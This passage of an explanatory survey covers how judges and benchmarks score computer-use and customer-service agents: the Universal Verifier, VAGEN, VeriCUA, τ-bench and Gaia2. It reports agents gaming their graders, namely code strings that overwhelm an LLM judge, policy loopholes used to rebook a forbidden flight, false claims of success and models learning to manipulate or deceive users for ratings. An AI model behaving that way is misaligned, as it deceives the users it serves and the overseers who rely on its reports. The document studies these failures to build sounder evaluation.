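*Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) instead estimates the judge's two error rates on a separate sample and uses them to adjust the rewards. This improved the results by only one or two percentage points. The method also assumes that the error rates stay roughly constant, though the paper acknowledges that they may change during training.

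### The Universal Verifier, step by step

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, describe a more elaborate passive judge for web tasks, which they call the Universal Verifier. Microsoft Research developed it with the company Browserbase. It uses language models in a fixed sequence:

1. A model writes a list of criteria from the task description alone, before it receives any of the trajectory. Each criterion is worth a number of points.
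2. A model gives a first score based on the agent's actions and statements, without the screenshots.
3. A model rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion. The program keeps the most relevant few for every criterion, so a crucial picture from the middle of a long attempt is less likely to go unused.
4. A model describes what the chosen screenshots show and removes any criterion whose condition did not arise.
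5. A model scores the criteria again using this evidence. Where a screenshot contradicts the agent's claim, the screenshot counts.
6. A separate pass looks for side effects that the criteria did not anticipate.
7. A model decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

The last step classifies the agent's errors and locates them in the trajectory. The whole process took 65 language model calls for one attempt with 47 screenshots and three criteria.

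In an early version of the verifier, a single model call both wrote the criteria and scored the attempt, and the model tended to write criteria that the agent had already met. Other early criteria covered things nobody had requested. For example, one task was to find a concert on Eventbrite and songs by its performers on Spotify, but the criteria also required ticket information and web links. A good attempt therefore earned 5 points out of 9 and failed. Under the revised criteria, it earned 5 out of 6. The researchers informally estimated that better criteria accounted for about half of the verifier's improvement.

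Comparing screenshots with the agents' claims caught some small errors. One agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a standard score by 6.2%, but the research summary on its screen gave 2.8%.

### Separate scores for process and outcome

The Universal Verifier gives two scores. The outcome score is 1 if the user got what they wanted and 0 otherwise. The process score measures how well the agent worked, given the obstacles it met:

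process score = (sum of points earned) / (sum of points available)

Both sums include only the criteria that apply. Suppose a user asks an agent to find a shop's cheapest blue kettle with at least four stars and put two in the basket. The agent should also apply a discount code if the page shows one, and state the total price with delivery. It finds the right kettle, but the shop requires a login to use the basket. The agent has no password, so it stops and reports the problem.

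| Criterion | Points available | Points earned | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the right kettle | 4 | 4 | The screenshots confirm the choice |
| Put two in the basket | 3 | 3 | The login page is outside the agent's control |
| Apply a discount code, if there is one | 2 | not counted | The page shows no code |
| State the total price with delivery | 3 | 2 | The agent leaves out delivery |

The process score is (4 + 3 + 2) / (4 + 3 + 3) = 0.9, and the outcome score is 0 because the basket is empty. Rosset and colleagues count a process score of at least 0.8 as a success. If the discount code had counted against the agent, the score would have been 9/12 = 0.75, and the attempt would have failed on process too.

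In a real case, an agent had to compare delivery options for a car part and put the part in the basket. It could have filled the basket if it had opened an account in the user's name. The check for side effects should then detect the account, which nobody requested. That would lower the process score somewhat and almost certainly make the outcome a failure.

Each score has a drawback as a reward. The agent that reported the login page gets the same outcome score as one that never looked for a kettle. The process score gives full credit for stopping at an obstacle and reporting it, so an agent trained on this score alone would have little reason to look for a legitimate way around it. Rosset and colleagues did not train an agent on either score.

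### How often the Universal Verifier agreed with people

Rosset and colleagues compared their verifier with two existing judges on two sets of attempts by one agent, Fara-7B. Microsoft's annotators labelled 140 attempts, and annotators managed by Browserbase labelled another 106. The table shows agreement on outcomes. Cohen's κ measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates.

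| Judge and model | Microsoft κ | Microsoft FPR | Microsoft FNR | Browserbase κ | Browserbase FPR | Browserbase FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 0.31 | 45% | 24% | 0.13 | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 10% | 44% | 0.36 | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 | 22% | 33% | 0.26 | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 7% | 57% | 0.31 | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 1% | 32% | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |

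When given a newer model, the older judges accepted fewer failures but rejected more successes, and they still agreed with people less than the Universal Verifier did. This supports the researchers' view that most of the verifier's advantage comes from its design.

Both sets make the verifier look somewhat more accurate than it is. Rosset refined it over 32 experiments by comparing its verdicts with the labels in the Microsoft set. The Browserbase labels in the table come from annotators who had already read the verifier's verdict and reasons. With the labels they gave beforehand, the verifier's agreement with them was only κ = 0.39, and it rejected 62% of the attempts they considered successful. Two annotators working independently agreed more closely (κ = 0.57). So for outcomes on this set, the paper's claim that the verifier agrees with people about as often as they agree with each other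 depends on the labels given after annotators had read the verifier's reasons.

Some of the annotators' changes were real corrections. Of the 34 outcome labels that changed, 31 went from success to failure. In one task, an agent had to find the cheapest used Porsche that met several conditions, and the annotator accepted its choice until they read in the verifier's report that the same search results included a cheaper one. The low false positive rate is also more trustworthy than the κ, since it was 5% even against the labels the annotators gave before reading the report.

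### A switch that the screenshot does not show

The Universal Verifier makes better use of the recording than earlier judges did, but it cannot use evidence that isn't in the recording. Cui and colleagues give an example from OSWorld-Verified in which a user wants Ubuntu's "Do Not Disturb" mode turned on. The agent opens the notification panel, where the switch is off, and clicks it. The panel closes, and the next screenshot shows only the desktop. The agent reports that the mode is on.

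The click may have turned on the switch, or the panel may have closed before the click registered. Both produce the same screenshots, list of actions and report, so a passive judge has no basis for scoring them differently. If clicks like this one work 60% of the time, a judge that accepts all such attempts misjudges 40% of them, and one that rejects them all misjudges 60%. A more capable model might estimate the success rate more accurately, but it still could not tell which attempts had worked.

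A designer can let the judge abstain. *OS-Themis* (2026) instructs its verifier to answer "uncertain" when the evidence is insufficient and to explain what is missing. If training then counts uncertain attempts as failures, the agent has a reason to reopen the panel and leave the switch visible. The survey of GUI agents describes SmartSnap, a system that trains agents to collect such evidence for a judge. But the agent then controls what the judge sees, much as the simulated robot hand did when it moved in front of the camera.

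In the Ubuntu case, the switch was still off. Cui and colleagues found this out because their verifier could use the machine after the agent had stopped, and it reopened the panel.

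## Computer-use agents scored by a judge that inspects the machine afterwards

Reopening the panel is an example of active verification, in which a verifier gathers new evidence from the environment after the agent has stopped. The verifier, usually a second agent, can open files, read settings and click through menus before it sets the reward. It can use evidence that the recording lacks if that evidence is still on the machine. In the example of the report emailed to the wrong Dana, it could find the recipient's address in the mail program's Sent folder. It could not detect an event that left no trace or learn of a wish that the user never wrote down.

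### Three stages of checking in VAGEN

Cui and colleagues call their verifier VAGEN. Live inspection takes time, so VAGEN tries cheaper evidence first:

1. The verifier receives the task, the final screenshot and a summary of each step the agent took. A language model writes the summary and leaves out the agent's plans, which may be mistaken. If the evidence is clear, the verifier gives its verdict and stops.
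2. If not, it uses the summary to choose earlier screenshots that might settle the question.
3. If it is still unsure, it inspects the live machine. It can run shell commands or short Python programs, or use the mouse and keyboard.

In the "Do Not Disturb" case, the earlier screenshots did not make clear whether the mode was on, so the verifier took a new one. It showed a notification, which suggested that the mode was off. The verifier then opened the wrong menu, closed it, and found the panel with the switch.

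Live inspection can also keep a judge from rejecting a successful attempt. In a case from *Interactive Reward Agent*, an agent changed a spreadsheet by typing a command, but the open window kept showing the old values. A judge that saw only the screenshots rejected the attempt. The paper's verifier, which lists the conditions for success and checks each one with tools, read the file and accepted the attempt.

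### Is checking easier than doing?

Cui and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both the agent and the verifier on OSWorld-Verified. As the agent, it completed 55.9% of the tasks and took an average of 28.5 steps. As the verifier, it agreed with the benchmark's scripts on 83.1% of those attempts and took an average of 17.4 steps. The researchers conclude that many tasks are easier to verify than to solve.

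The two percentages are not directly comparable, because a verifier chooses between only two answers. A verifier that accepted every attempt would have agreed with the scripts 55.9% of the time. For a weaker agent that succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks, a verifier that rejected every attempt would have agreed 77.6% of the time, not far below VAGEN's 85.0%.

Comparing verifiers on the same attempts is more informative. VAGEN agreed with human labels on 92.9% of Claude's attempts, and the best passive judge agreed on 84.7%. The published precision and recall imply that VAGEN accepted about 11% of the failed attempts and the passive judge about 24%. Removing VAGEN's live tools lowered its agreement with the scripts from 83.1% to 78.5%. The mouse and keyboard mattered most, since restoring only shell commands and Python programs raised agreement to just 79.4%.

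Active verifiers have also worked as a source of rewards for training. When Cui and colleagues trained the weaker agent with VAGEN, its success rate rose from 22.4% to 34.3%. The next best verifier, which also inspected the machine, raised it to 30.5%. In *Interactive Reward Agent*, agents trained on OSWorld tasks reached 34.9% success with rewards from the benchmark's scripts and 34.0% with rewards from the paper's verifier. Training on automatically generated tasks without scripts gave 33.5%, which suggests that developers could train agents on many more tasks without writing a check for each.

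### A judge that learns what to check

VAGEN relies on an existing model's judgement about where to look and when to stop. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, trained a model to make these two decisions. They divided the verifier into a judge, which they trained, and a probe, which they left unchanged. The probe is a computer-use agent that carries out the judge's checks:

1. The judge receives the task, the agent's actions and the latest screenshots. It writes three to five checks and marks each as satisfied, violated or unresolved.
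2. If every check is satisfied, the verdict is success. If any check is violated, the verdict is failure.
3. Otherwise, the probe receives the unresolved checks and inspects the live machine for up to 15 steps. It returns an updated status for the checks, with screenshots as evidence.
4. The judge reviews this evidence and can send the probe back once more.

One task was to add a speaker's planned remarks to the notes of every slide in a presentation. GPT-5.4, used as the judge without special training, instructed the probe to compare all the slides with the planned remarks. The probe kept scrolling and never reached a conclusion. The trained judge instructed the probe to look for a slide without notes, and one such slide was enough to establish failure. This saves work only when the attempt has failed, because confirming success still requires checking every slide.

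A check also works better if it specifies where the probe should look. In another task, the agent had to disable a feature called Presenter Console. The trained judge's check included the menu containing the setting, and the probe found the setting in two steps. When a check named only the feature, the probe gave up after nine steps.

### Why each end state allows only one attempt

Training can run an agent eight times on the same task from the same saved starting point and compare the results. The judge's starting point is harder to reproduce because it is whatever state the agent left behind. Repeating the agent's clicks may lead to a different state, and two machines with identical screenshots may differ in unsaved edits or other hidden details. The judge's inspection also changes the machine. Wang and colleagues therefore let the judge make one attempt per end state and compared its rewards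 across a batch of different end states.

The limit is partly practical. Cui and colleagues point out that a snapshot of the virtual machine could restore the end state, but making and loading snapshots takes considerable time and storage.

With only one attempt, training cannot compare what happens with and without inspection. Wang and colleagues built that comparison into the judge's reward:

| Verdict | Without inspection | With inspection |
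|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Incorrect | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Unresolved or invalid | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Let q be the probability that a verdict based on the recording is correct, and q′ the probability after inspection. Leaving aside unresolved cases, the expected rewards are:

without inspection: 1.0q − 0.7(1 − q) = 1.7q − 0.7

with inspection: 0.7q′ − 0.3(1 − q′) = q′ − 0.3

If inspection always reveals the truth, a judge that inspects earns 0.7. It earns more by skipping the inspection whenever q is above about 0.82, so a judge that is 85% sure should not inspect, even though inspecting would remove all doubt.

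This trade-off could cause problems when an agent trains on the judge's verdicts. Suppose clicking a switch and closing the panel works 85% of the time, and the recording looks the same whether it works or fails. The judge would learn to accept every such attempt, so the agent would earn no extra reward for making sure the switch had moved. Wang and colleagues also keep the judge fixed while the agent trains, so the judge would go on accepting these attempts even if they began to fail more often.

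### How often did the trained judge agree with the scripts?

The judge first learned to imitate about 1,270 verification records from a larger model, Kimi-K2.6, whose verdicts had matched those of OSWorld's scripts. It then trained by reinforcement learning on 280 OSWorld tasks, again with the scripts' results as the standard for a correct verdict. Wang and colleagues tested it on new attempts at OSWorld tasks and on two benchmarks absent from its training, one for phones and one for websites. All the judges in the table could use the probe.

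| Judge | OSWorld | MobileWorld | WebArena-Verified | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 81.88% | 64.00% | 58.50% | 68.13% |
| Kimi-K2.6, prompted | 75.85% | 74.00% | 59.00% | 69.62% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, prompted | 73.73% | 73.50% | 61.50% | 69.58% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, trained | 82.00% | 77.50% | 62.75% | 74.08% |

The three prompted judges differ greatly in size but all averaged 68% to 70%, while the trained judge reached 74.08%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the checking strategy matters more than model size. The OSWorld results support this less clearly, because GPT-5.4 did about as well there without training. The other two benchmarks contributed only 100 attempts each, so the 1.25-point gain on WebArena-Verified could easily be due to chance.

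Two other results are stronger evidence. Training raised the average of a 1-billion-parameter judge from 50.51% to 71.62%. When the trained 4-billion-parameter judge could not use the probe, its agreement on OSWorld fell from 82.00% to 74.09%.

About a quarter of the trained judge's verdicts still disagreed with the reference, but the reference can also be wrong. When Cui and colleagues replaced the scripts' labels with human ones, VAGEN's disagreement rate on Claude's attempts fell from 16.9% to 7.1%, so more than half of its apparent mistakes were errors in the scripts' labels. In *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a judge based on GPT-5.5 disagreed with the scripts on 71 of about 1,000 attempts. A person who did not know which verdict came from the judge agreed with the judge on 48 of the 71.

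The trained judge's true error rate may therefore be well below a quarter. However, the scripts also provided the judge's training reward. If a script always rejects a valid solution, such as changing Chrome's language with a typed command, the judge is trained to reject it too, and closer agreement with the scripts would make it less accurate. Human labels would reveal this, but Wang and colleagues used only the scripts as their reference.

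Their test also left out unstable cases. They kept an attempt only if repeating its actions six times always gave the same outcome and similar final screenshots. During training, the judge also has to score unstable end states.

### Nine more tasks out of 280

Wang and colleagues then used the judge to train an agent on 206 OSWorld tasks that each involved one application, and held out 74 tasks that required several. The table shows the share of tasks the agent solved at least once in four attempts.

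| Source of the reward | All 280 tasks | 74 held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 43.93% | 17.57% |
| ZeroGUI, a passive judge | 45.36% | 20.27% |
| VeriCUA's judge, prompted | 45.71% | 20.27% |
| VeriCUA's judge, trained | 47.14% | 22.97% |

The trained judge raised the agent's score by 3.21 points overall (nine more tasks out of 280) and by 5.40 points on the held-out tasks (four more out of 74). It added four more tasks overall than the prompted judge did, two of them held out.

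Differences this small could come from chance variation between training runs. Wan and colleagues repeated some of their runs and found a standard deviation of about 2.0 points in test success. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) retrained a computer-use agent many times to study this variation. They estimate that if other experiments vary as much as theirs, a single-run improvement of the size researchers usually publish would have the wrong sign about a third of the time. Their training method was different, so the estimate may not apply to VeriCUA.

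The experiment also provides little evidence about the value of inspection, because the trained judge tried to use the probe in only 4.28% of its verdicts during the agent's training and based nearly all the others on the recording alone. The trained judge agreed with the scripts 81.4% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the prompted judge. Its false negative rate was also lower, at 4.6% versus 10.0%.

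These figures suggest that most of the remaining errors were false positives. The judge disagreed with the scripts on 18.6% of attempts. False negatives account for at most 4.6% of all attempts and unresolved verdicts for another 0.4%, so the judge accepted work that the script had rejected in at least 13.6% of attempts. Some of that work may have been correct, given how often scripts reject valid solutions. In the other cases, the judge rewarded the agent for failing, perhaps partly because the judge has an incentive to skip inspection.

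### Side effects and cost

Inspecting a computer can change its state. Opening an email marks it as read, and closing a window can discard unsaved work. VeriCUA instructs its probe not to save, edit or delete anything. In one experiment, Cui and colleagues imposed a similar rule on VAGEN's verifier, using instructions and a second language model that screened its actions. VAGEN did only slightly worse without the rule, which suggests that the verifier rarely damaged important evidence.

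*Interactive Reward Agent* roughly measures how much inspection can disturb the result being judged. It replayed 321 recorded attempts and ran the benchmark's scripts after each verifier had finished. The scripts counted 171 successes after the passive judges, but only 152 to 164 after three versions of the interactive verifier. Replays can also vary on their own, so inspection may not have caused the whole drop. Running the script last can make a verifier look more accurate than it is, because one that breaks a correct result and then reports failure will agree with the script. Wang and colleagues avoided this in training by recording the script's result before the probe started.

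On a real computer, the verifier could also delete files or expose private data. Cui and colleagues recommend running it in an isolated environment with limited permissions.

Each inspection also costs money and keeps the machine occupied. With GPT-5.5, a verdict from the first and last screenshots took about 3,050 tokens (the units of text that language models process). The interactive verifier took a median of 14,900 tokens and a mean of 59,500, because a few inspections ran much longer than the rest. The verifier was 86.9% accurate, compared with 78.5% for the screenshot judge. Cui and colleagues' training run required about 96,000 verdicts, from 6,000 tasks with 16 attempts each. At the mean token count, the verifier would use 5.7 billion tokens for that many verdicts, compared with 0.3 billion for the screenshot judge.

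Careful design can reduce this. VAGEN used fewer screenshots per verdict than a passive judge that received the last 15, though it produced about 46% more text. VeriCUA's trained judge used roughly half as many probe tokens as GPT-5.4 prompted with examples.

A judge may sometimes need only a better way to read the recording. Wan and colleagues built a passive judge that searches a written timeline of the attempt and examines one screenshot at a time. Agents trained with this judge had a success rate on the test tasks 3.3 percentage points higher than agents trained with the scripts' rewards, averaged over two agents and three types of software.

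### Can an agent learn to fool the inspector?

Most of the evidence on this question comes from passive judges, which do not inspect the machine. Wan and colleagues trained an agent with each of three such judges for 75 steps while the scripts scored the same attempts in the background. If the agent is learning to exploit a judge, that judge's pass rate should rise faster than the scripts'.

| Judge | Rise in the judge's pass rate | Rise in the scripts' pass rate |
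|---|---|---|
| CUAJudge | 30.1 points | 5.1 points |
| SeekJudge, Wan and colleagues' own | 13.7 points | 9.5 points |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 points | 5.0 points |

The scripts did not confirm 25 points of the rise with CUAJudge. The scripts sometimes reject valid solutions, but this is unlikely to explain so large a gap, because such rejections would have had to become much more common within 75 steps.

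Wang and colleagues did not report separate pass rates like these for VeriCUA. They found that the trained judge agreed with the scripts more often than the prompted one throughout the agent's training, although its lead shrank from 4.2 points in the first half to 3.2 in the second. This comparison does not show whether the agent was exploiting both judges.

High accuracy is not much protection by itself. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied language models that judged answers to mathematics problems. Some of these judges accepted meaningless answers, such as a single opening bracket. The researchers first taught a small model to produce 14 kinds of bad answer at different rates, then trained it against each judge. They predicted which kind would take over from what they call exposure:

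exposure = (answers per training step) × (share that are of this kind) × (rate at which the judge accepts them)

Exposure is the number of rewards that a kind of bad answer earns per step at the start. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the kind with the highest exposure took over first. The kind that the judge accepted most often took over first in only six. The model exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs on hard problems, but exploited a judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one. This happened because the more accurate judge was more lenient towards the bad answers that the model produced.

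By the same reasoning, inspection should lower the acceptance rate for failures that the recording hides, but only when the judge chooses to inspect the machine. A developer could estimate the exposure of each kind of failure before training by having people label a sample of the agent's own attempts.

An inspector also works on a machine the agent has just controlled and reads files the agent may have written. *Gaia2* (2026) reports a related exploit. During training, an agent learned to put strings of increasingly complex code into its actions, which overwhelmed the language model checking them and led it to accept failed attempts. Adding a check on the style of the text stopped this.

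Another defence is to keep updating the judge. According to *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, a system called WebRL trains its reward model on the agent's recent attempts, much as VICE did for robots. The survey still describes keeping judges reliable during long training runs as an open challenge.

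## Service agents whose users' wishes are not in the records

A verifier can inspect a machine for a file or a setting, but it can't detect a wish that the user never wrote down. Such wishes are common in customer service. A passenger who asks to change a flight may want to arrive before dinner or pay no more than $100 extra, and may mention neither unless the agent asks. The airline's records contain the booking but not these conditions. τ-bench, a benchmark that the AI company Sierra launched in June 2024, addresses this by using invented customers whose wishes are known in advance.

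### How τ-bench scores a conversation

1. A language model plays the customer. It follows instructions about what the customer wants and will accept, which the agent doesn't receive.
2. The agent receives the airline's policy and tools for searching and changing bookings. It talks to the customer and makes any changes.
3. The grading program compares the final database with the one that an annotator expected.
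4. For some tasks, the program also searches the agent's messages for required text, such as a price.

The reward is the product of the two checks:

r = [final database = expected database] × [messages contain all the required text]

Each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. If a task has no required text, the second bracket is always 1.

The main advantage of this reward is that an agent cannot earn a high score by persuasion. Sierra explains in *𝜏³-Bench*, its announcement of the 2026 version, that success in the new banking tasks depends on correct database updates, not on how convincing the conversation sounds. Agents often sound convincing when they have failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined 9,876 conversations from the public leaderboard of τ²-bench, the 2025 version. It classified 45% of the 393 failed airline conversations as "false success",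 in which the agent treated the task as done. A judge that accepted the agent's account, as some screenshot judges did, would have passed many of these conversations.

### A correct booking and a misinformed customer

Suppose the hidden instructions describe a customer who wants to move a flight from Tuesday to Wednesday, arrive before 6 p.m. and pay at most $100 extra. Flights at 10:00 and 11:00 both qualify, and each costs $80 extra. The annotator expected the 10:00 flight, and the task has no required text.

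| Behaviour | Final database | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books the 10:00 flight and mentions the $80 charge | As expected | 1 | 1 |
| Books the 10:00 flight but tells the customer the change is free | As expected | 1 | 0 |
| Books the 11:00 flight and mentions the $80 charge | Different | 0 | 1 |
| Claims to have booked the 10:00 flight but changes nothing | Unchanged | 0 | 0 |

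In the second row, the database correctly records a charge that the customer doesn't know about. Requiring the agent's messages to include "80" would catch an agent that never mentioned the amount. But an agent could pass by writing "you won't have to pay the usual $80", because the program only searches for those characters.

Comparing the agent's claim in the transcript with the charge in the database would reveal this mistake. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) gives a language-model judge the airline's policy, the expected result and the whole conversation, so that it can look for faults even when the database is correct. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) have a coding agent write a separate checking program for each task. The program receives the messages and copies of the database from before and after the conversation. It can check, for example, that the agent asked for confirmation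 before a refund and reported the refund afterwards.

The programs agreed well with τ²-bench's official verdicts (κ = 0.79). But this agreement is an imperfect measure of the programs, because the official check ignores most of what the agent tells the customer, so a program that rejected the false claim about the free change would score lower.

### When a different outcome would also do

The third row of the table shows the opposite problem. The customer would be happy with the 11:00 flight, but the annotator chose the other one. An annotator can avoid this by adding conditions until only one flight qualifies, but real customers seldom have such specific requirements.

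One airline benchmark task is hard to judge. A distressed customer asks to change a basic economy booking. The policy forbids this, so the annotator expected a refusal. But the policy also lets passengers change cabin and allows flight changes in the higher cabins. Claude Opus 4.5 found that it could upgrade the customer first and then change the flights. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* calls this solution "legitimate" and says the benchmark scored it as a failure because nobody had anticipated it.

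In the model's system card, a longer technical report, Anthropic describes the same behaviour as exploiting a loophole to reach an outcome the policy was meant to prevent. The model also sometimes cancelled a booking and made a new one, on the grounds that this was not a "modification". When Anthropic revised the policy to explicitly rule out every way of making a change, the model stopped using the loopholes.

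The two descriptions differ on whose wishes count. The customer got the new flights, but the airline presumably wanted to keep its rule. Neither the database nor the customer's hidden instructions establish whose wishes should count, so the reward is based on the annotator's view.

### An agent that does nothing

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a list of ways agent benchmarks can go wrong, and applied it to ten benchmarks. For τ-bench, they tested an agent that returned an empty response and stopped. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o, and 6% of the retail tasks.

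Some customers ask for things the agent should refuse. In one task, the customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the ticket, find that it is non-refundable and turn down the request. A correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, and the task has no required text, so an agent that does nothing also satisfies both conditions in the reward formula.

Zhu and colleagues also tested an agent that printed all the data it could access. It passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, because a long enough printout will contain a short required text such as "4".

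The flaw also distorts τ-bench's measure of reliability, pass^k, which is the probability that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task. This probability normally falls as k grows, since most agents are inconsistent. The agent that does nothing always behaves the same way, so it scores 38% for any k.

If the database comparison were used as a training reward, an agent would have no reason to look up the ticket before refusing. It would earn 1 whether it investigated first or refused at once, and investigating would only add opportunities to make a wrong change. The other tasks limit this problem, because an agent that refuses everything earns nothing on them, but an agent could still learn to refuse any request that sounds like a forbidden one.

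### What later versions corrected

According to Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page, 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known faults, such as wrong answer keys or contradictions in the policy. Princeton HAL also offers a version without them.

Faults like these can hide real differences between agents. On τ²-bench's original airline tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% and the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70%. After Anthropic corrected the tasks, including their treatment of the policy loopholes, the scores rose to 87.8% and 77.4%. Anthropic sent its corrections to Sierra, whose τ³-bench includes community fixes, many of them from Anthropic and an Amazon audit. Sierra reports that these fixes removed incorrect expected actions and ambiguities, and tightened the scoring.

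*J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, counts empty and malformed outputs as failures. It also applied this rule to the English tasks, where small models such as Qwen3.5-4B lost a substantial part of their scores and strong models lost little. An agent that writes "I'm sorry, I can't do that" without looking anything up would still pass.

The underlying flaw remained in November 2026, when Zhang and colleagues published an audit of 146 airline and banking tasks. The audit apparently covers the corrected version, since the banking tasks first appeared in τ³-bench. The correct solution to 24 of the airline tasks leaves the database unchanged, and an agent that did nothing got full marks on 23 of them. The benchmark has a separate check for whether the agent took the expected actions, which could include looking up the ticket, but these tasks don't use it.

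The audit also tested almost-correct solutions, which a program made by leaving out one of the expected actions or slightly changing one value. On 33 further tasks, the official check accepted at least one of these faulty versions, and on average it caught only 53% of them. The check passed every test on the remaining 89 tasks. It never rejected a correct solution that differed harmlessly from the expected one, but the harmless differences were changes such as an extra search. The audit did not test whether the check would accept another flight that suited the customer equally well.

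### Comparing each change in Gaia2

*Gaia2*, from February 2026, compares actions instead of final databases. Its tasks take place on a simulated phone with apps for email, messages, calendars, taxis and so on. The agent can read and search as much as it likes. The verifier compares only the actions that change something with a reference list written by a person:

1. The agent must have used the same tools as the reference, the same number of times.
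2. Some fields must match exactly, such as which email the agent replied to.
3. A language model judges whether free text, such as the body of the reply, is equivalent to the reference text.
4. Each action must come after any others that it depends on. Independent actions can come in any order.
5. If the task specifies a delay, the action must occur between 5 seconds before and 25 seconds after the expected time.

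Messages to the user count as actions, which addresses both false positives in τ-bench. An agent that does nothing fails because the required message is missing, and one that misinforms the user should fail because its message differs from the reference. The verifier can also detect an agent that puts an appointment in the wrong place and then corrects the mistake, which a comparison of final states would miss.

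Gaia2's verifier accepts only one set of changes as correct. If the reference solution sends a text through the Chats app and the agent sends the same text through the Messages app, the attempt fails. Gaia2 reduces this problem by having users state their wishes in unusual detail. One user asks which city most of their friends live in and tells the agent to break any tie alphabetically. Even in tasks that test how an agent handles ambiguity, the request must tell the agent to report any conflict it finds, because users differ in how often they want to be asked. Gaia2 therefore makes wishes easier to check mainly by making them explicit, so it provides little evidence about whether an agent can discover a wish that the user has left out.

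### How an agent confused the judge

The language-model judge was the weak point when the researchers used the verifier as a reward. The exploit described in the previous section, in which complicated code fooled the judge, arose in search tasks. The agent's only counted action in these tasks is its answer to the user, so the reward depended almost entirely on the judge, with few exact checks to catch a bad answer.

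In one case, the agent had to find the person with whom the user had the most appointments. It wrote that it had counted the appointments, but then gave a long tangle of conditional instructions instead of a name. A style check that was the same for every task stopped this. The check can reject gibberish without being given the right answer, but it would not catch a well-written wrong answer.

### Testing the verifier with altered references

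The Gaia2 researchers test the verifier by altering the reference actions in ways that have a known correct verdict. For example, swapping two independent messages should not change the verdict, whereas replying to the wrong email should turn success into failure. If the verifier gives a different verdict from the known one, the verifier has a fault. These tests are quick to run after every revision, and the audit of τ²-bench used the same idea. But the researchers point out that the tests catch only mistakes somebody anticipated, and that the altered actions may not resemble what a real agent does.

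They therefore also labelled 450 real attempts by hand. The verifier agreed with 98% of the labels, and 99% of the attempts it accepted had succeeded. When the same language model received all the actions and criteria at once and gave a single verdict, it agreed with only 72% of the labels, and nearly half of the attempts it accepted had failed. Dividing the work into small checks, most of them exact, made the verdicts much more accurate. However, the attempts came from various models run on the benchmark, not from an agent trained against the verifier.

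### The customer's own reaction as the reward

Real conversations have no hidden instructions or annotator's answer, so a company that wants to train on them could instead base the reward on the customer's reaction, such as a rating at the end of the chat. In the flight example, this would correctly reward the agent that booked the 11:00 flight. But it would also reward the agent that described an $80 change as free and the agent that only claimed to have made the booking, because both customers would leave the chat satisfied.

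Requiring both a good rating and the expected database state would deny a reward to the agent with the imaginary booking, but not to the one with the hidden charge, which passes both checks. A rating collected after the customer's card statement arrived might catch the charge, but it would delay the reward by weeks.

By a rough estimate from the leaderboard study, a rating at the end of the chat could reward up to 45% of failed airline conversations if every customer believed the agent. In telecom tasks, where the agent helps customers troubleshoot their devices, false successes made up only 3% of failures. One likely reason is that customers can tell whether their phone works but cannot see the airline's database.

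Customer satisfaction also leaves out the interests of everyone else. A passenger would be happy to get a refund on a non-refundable ticket, so a reward based on ratings would encourage the agent to break the airline's rules.

An agent may also learn to influence the user's reaction directly. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users and found that the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify them and behaved appropriately with everyone else. A company that checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss the manipulation.

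Later evidence concerns chatbots more than service agents, but it shows that a pleasant conversation can contain wrong answers. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) estimated that training for a warm tone increased wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on the original questions and by 11.0 points when the user had stated a mistaken belief. The training targeted warmth rather than user ratings, so the result bears on satisfaction only to the extent that users like warm answers.

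*Position* (2026), which argues for optimizing models for users' well-being, points out that approval in the moment can conflict with a person's longer-term interests. It describes conversations in which frightened users developed delusions while a chatbot kept affirming their interpretation of events. Such replies may earn good ratings at the time. The paper also mentions that OpenAI withdrew updates that had made its models overly flattering, which suggests that the problem extends beyond rare cases.

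However, the flattery may start before a model is trained on people's ratings. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traced sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and adopt their views, through the stages of training and found that it arises mainly while a model learns to predict text and imitate example answers. This weakens the common claim that human approval is the main cause, but approval is still not a safe reward. If a model already flatters users and flattery earns above-average ratings, training on those ratings will make it flatter them more.

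## Human raters who see only part of what the agent did

A customer who gives a good rating after hearing that a flight change was free is rating what they believe happened, and so is anyone who judges an agent from a log, a summary or a short video. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses mathematically what such ratings teach an agent trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the comparison method that Christiano and colleagues used for simulated robots. One example in the paper is ChatGPT, whose users rate answers based on web pages they haven't seen.

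### What a rater sees, believes and expects

The model describes the rater with three quantities:

- **The observation map**, O, turns a trajectory h into what the rater sees, O(h), such as a log. Different trajectories can produce the same log.
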